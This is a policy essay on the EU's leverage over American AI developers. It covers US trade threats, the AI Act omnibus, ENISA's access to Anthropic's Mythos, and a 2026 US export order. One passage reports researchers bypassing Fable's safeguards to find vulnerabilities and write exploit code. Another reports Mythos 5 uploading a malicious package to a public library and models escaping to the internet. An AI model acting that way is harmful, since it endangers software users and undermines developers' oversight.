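Even where the AI Act clearly applies, the Commission has to be willing to enforce it. A heavy fine or a block could lead the US government to retaliate on the developer's behalf. A block would also take the model away from European organisations that need it. Both outcomes would hurt Europe, which makes its threat to close the market less credible.

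### American threats over EU digital rules

In July 2025, the EU and the United States struck a trade deal that capped US tariffs on EU goods at 15%. A month later, Trump threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" and limits on technology and chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory, according to National Technology News' *EU rejects tariff threat as Trump attacks digital services rules*. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate and had kept its digital rules out of the deal for that reason (The Irish Times, *EU stands its ground on digital rules despite Trump warning*, 2025).

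Most of the threats concerned the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content on large online platforms. The AI Act was a secondary target, though CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* notes that people in Washington often bundle all these laws together.

After the EU fined Google $3.5 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we set our own regulations", as the Washington Examiner's *EU defends tech rules as Trump threatens retaliation* reported.

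Visiting Brussels in November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered an exchange. He said the EU did not have to abolish its rules but should find a "balanced approach that works for us" (reproduced by Youboox). The two sides would then deal with the 50% US tariffs on European steel and aluminium. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, refused in December, saying "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025)).

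A day later, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named SAP, DHL and Mistral, among others, according to Transport Topics. The same month, the United States imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had accused Altman of blackmail (Bloomberg Government's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025)).

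The dispute escalated again in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed talks but insisted on its regulatory autonomy.

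The threat of new tariffs was credible because the administration was already using Section 301 to replace Trump's biggest tariffs, which the Supreme Court had struck down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion in costs, more than five times the Google fine. American importers would bear part of that, but much of the rest would fall on European manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

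The EU kept fining American companies anyway. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that supported the investigation, complained that European policymakers "either don’t listen or don’t care" (ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301 to Counter the EU* (2026)).

But fines alone don't show how strictly Brussels enforces its laws. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions* reports that Brussels refused to repeal its laws but indicated it might apply them less strictly. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". A regulator can give way by opening a case late, asking for less or settling on lenient terms, and outsiders would find it hard to tell any of these from ordinary caution.

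The AI Office is especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure because it has wide discretion to choose informal talks over formal proceedings, and because nearly all the developers it could fine heavily are American. How it handles its pending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore a better test of its independence than the EU's statements about sovereignty.

### What the digital omnibus changed

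The EU has formally loosened the AI Act once, through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the final text followed on 29 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the omnibus |
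|---|---|
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Later deadlines: December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | Extra time, until 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market |
| Overlap with EU machinery law | Less duplication |
| Help for small companies | Now open to somewhat larger ones |
| Personal data used to detect bias | Wider legal basis for using it |
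| Banned uses | New bans, including one on "nudification" apps |
| AI Office | More power over some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms |
| General-purpose models | Same main duties, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 as planned |

The EU's largest concession was more time to comply, and it kept the duties that matter most to frontier developers. Lewis Silkin stresses that the underlying high-risk duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, stayed the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* report that the EU reduced some duplicate requirements but also added bans and gave the AI Office a larger role.

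### American pressure or European lobbying

The omnibus came during a year of American threats, but its timing is as consistent with European lobbying as with a concession to Trump. In July 2025, before Trump's tariff threat of August, 44 European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". American pressure may still have come first, since US officials had been criticising EU technology rules for months. Virkkunen was already refusing to trade the rules for a deal during an earlier pause in US tariffs, according to Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal*.

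The content of the package is better evidence. European manufacturers, banks and employers stood to gain a great deal from delaying the high-risk rules, and machine makers had a particular interest in avoiding two overlapping sets of safety requirements. If American pressure had shaped the package, it would probably have eased the duties of developers such as OpenAI and Google. Instead, those duties became enforceable on schedule, and the AI Office gained power over AI built into very large online platforms, many of which are American.

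Delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were unfinished. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that many companies welcomed the extra time to resolve technical uncertainties, though others worried that clear standards would arrive even later. The Commission presented the omnibus as a way to make the Act's implementation smooth and proportionate.

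European lobbying and unfinished standards therefore explain the omnibus better than American pressure does. American threats may still have contributed by making European politicians more anxious about competitiveness. American sellers of hiring software also benefited from the delay. Lutnick's offer over steel probably did not prompt the proposal, since he made it in Brussels several days after the Commission published its text.

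The survival of the EU's rules for general-purpose models is weaker evidence of European resolve than it looks. Washington was mainly demanding changes to the two platform laws, so the EU may have kept the model rules because nobody offered it much to drop them. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could lead Washington to press for changes to those rules too.

American pressure seems to have had little effect on the developers. Most of the large ones signed the Code of Practice although their government objected to it. CSIS suggests that some technology companies may see the administration's threats as a chance to win concessions. A company can comply with the current rules and still support its government's campaign for weaker ones.

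### Europe's request for Mythos

When a regulator bans a model, its own residents lose whatever the best available substitute cannot do. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023, programmers could turn to GitHub Copilot and other chatbots, and studies found no lasting damage. Losing a model with no close substitute could do more harm, particularly if hospitals and banks need it to find weaknesses in their computer systems before criminals do.

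Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview nearly fit that description. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing. These organisations could look for faults in their own software while most potential attackers had no comparable tool.

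The EU began asking for access at once but had no success for many weeks (heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). In May, 30 members of the European Parliament warned Virkkunen that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for such models and asked her to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. At the end of the month, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for the model (Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)).

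Anthropic agreed within days to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two then had to settle how ENISA would use the model securely (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). By September, five months after the original announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version. It still did not have the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

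The AI Act gave the EU little help in these negotiations. The Commission can evaluate a model that is on the EU market, but the Act does not require a developer to sell there, and threatening to block a model gives the Commission no leverage over a company that is already withholding it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, a few weeks before ENISA got access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Anthropic had accepted the request in principle two months before the powers took effect, so they can explain at most the final stage of the negotiations.

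ENISA's access to Mythos also complicates the EU's oversight of Anthropic. In the week that access became public, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The AI Office has to question Anthropic about such failures while ENISA depends on the company's goodwill for a defensive tool. The AI Office can still be strict, but banning Mythos would now also deprive ENISA of it.

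### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Three days later, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before making either product available to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

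The US order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. CEPS describes the US government as ordering the models offline worldwide, which is not strictly accurate. Companies can geoblock a country fairly easily, but a person's location does not reveal their citizenship. Bradford's fifth condition, that the product is costly to split, therefore held much more strongly for this order than for most European rules.

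The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but others with access to those models and the report could check this claim.

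In his letter, Lutnick instead said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect that the government was singling the company out (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

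### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

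The regulation was a poor match for the order because it concerns users linked to a short list of countries, whereas the order covered Canadians as well as Russians, whether or not they posed a security threat.

The department also had to treat answering a foreigner's question as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Fable users receive the model's answers but not its weights. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

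The government's best reply is that access may gradually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign competitor could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

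An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. A week later, Lutnick withdrew the controls. The order had its effect long before a court could have ruled on its legality. A company that receives such a letter will usually obey first, because breaking export law can be a crime and its executives live within reach of American prosecutors.

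### What Anthropic gave to end it

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations that protect critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls entirely, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

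Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised US agencies earlier pre-release access to its most capable models, quick reports on serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Some of this extended work already under way for nearly two years.

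The result can be compared with Italy's order against ChatGPT, the clearest case of a buyer's government getting changes out of a foreign developer.

| | Italian order, 2023 | US order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People it covered | Users in Italy | Foreign nationals everywhere |
| People who lost access | Users in Italy | All users |
| Length of the shutdown | About four weeks | 18 days |
| Changes before the return | Notices, objection forms, an age question | A new safety classifier |
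| Where the changes applied | Italy or Europe, mostly | Worldwide |
| Further promises | Stricter age checks, a publicity campaign | More government testing before release |

The American order changed the product for everyone and affected how Anthropic tests its models before release. These are the two results the EU has most trouble getting from outside. The classifier works alongside the model, so the order did not require Anthropic to retrain Fable.

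CEPS wrote during the shutdown that there was "absolutely no European say at all". That was true of the order, and Europe's influence remained limited afterwards. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which international partners could have Mythos 5. That coordination may partly explain ENISA's long wait, but the talks about secure access in Europe may explain it just as well.

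A home government can thus cut off supply to every country at once, while an importing country can close only its own market. Anthropic could escape European rules by giving up its European customers, but giving up its American customers would not have freed it from Washington's order.

Dependence limits the home government too. Washington's first exemption was for American organisations that wanted Mythos to defend themselves, so the order was also hurting the United States. The shutdown is weak evidence of how much damage a longer one would do in Europe, because Fable had been public for only three days, few organisations can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Banks would find it much harder to replace a model they had used for two years if a government switched it off.

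### The cards Europe holds

Europe has things that American companies and the US government want, including a large market. Steptoe's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* says the EU sees regulation partly as leverage to keep in case trade talks fail, and predicts that planned "Buy European" rules will shrink the market for American technology companies. The revenue at stake gives developers a reason to comply with EU rules, but it does little against an order from Washington. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back but could not serve them.

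Reducing Europe's purchases of American technology would also be slow. According to Funcas, the EU imports 80% of its digital technologies from the United States and China, and its companies rely heavily on American cloud services. A "Buy European" rule would first hurt the European buyers it pushed onto worse systems, such as hospitals.

Chip-making equipment could give Europe much more leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, including those on which American developers train their models. But existing machines would keep running for some time after a ban on new ones, and ASML would lose some of its best customers. The machines also contain important American parts, so Washington could retaliate against ASML directly. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, has restricted sales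 to China under American pressure, but using the same power against the United States would be a far bigger step. The threat might deter Washington from a years-long cutoff of Europe, but it would be far out of proportion to a dispute over one model's safety tests.

Joint action with other buyers could do more in an ordinary dispute. When a chip shortage let the invented developer recover 80% of its lost European earnings elsewhere, it could credibly threaten to leave the EU, because leaving would cost it $200 million a year and staying would cost $220 million. If countries with another 15% of its revenue enforced the same rule alongside the EU, leaving all of them would cost it $350 million. Its threat would no longer be credible, because staying would still cost about $220 million. The developer was already selling the compliant version worldwide, so staying would cost much more only if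 the additional regulators greatly increased its expected fines.

Some of the EU's possible partners face the same pressure. In April 2026, Greer told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea and Australia as well (The Korea Times (2026)). So far, this pressure has given each country a reason to seek its own settlement with Washington. Most have also chosen lighter AI rules than the EU's, so they would first have to agree on what to demand. A narrower agreement, such as accepting one another's safety tests or jointly requesting access to new models, looks more achievable. But a country that already has good access gains little by waiting for the rest. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had tested Mythos Preview while the EU was still asking for it.

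CEPS proposes regulating the platforms that distribute open models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and giving the AI Office the means to test cyber capabilities itself. Regulating the platforms could make dangerous models harder to find in Europe, but CEPS describes both GitHub and Hugging Face as US-anchored, so enforcement against them could bring the same American reaction as a fine on a developer. Testing by the AI Office would reduce the EU's dependence on what developers tell it.

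Competition between developers has produced the clearest results. In May, while Anthropic was holding back, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cybersecurity model and began contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic accepted ENISA's participation a few weeks later. It faced other pressures too, but OpenAI's offer gave it a commercial reason to agree. In September, ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

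This helps the EU against one American company, but not against the American government, which could restrict both. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, another developer limited a new model to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Washington cannot restrict Chinese open-weight models that Europeans have already downloaded, and CEPS cites a 2026 comparison in which the best open model was only 3.3% behind the best closed one. But these models tend to have weaker safeguards, so a European regulator that blocked an American model over safety could push users to less safe ones. Mistral would avoid both problems if its models were good enough, but USTR named it as one of the possible targets for retaliation.
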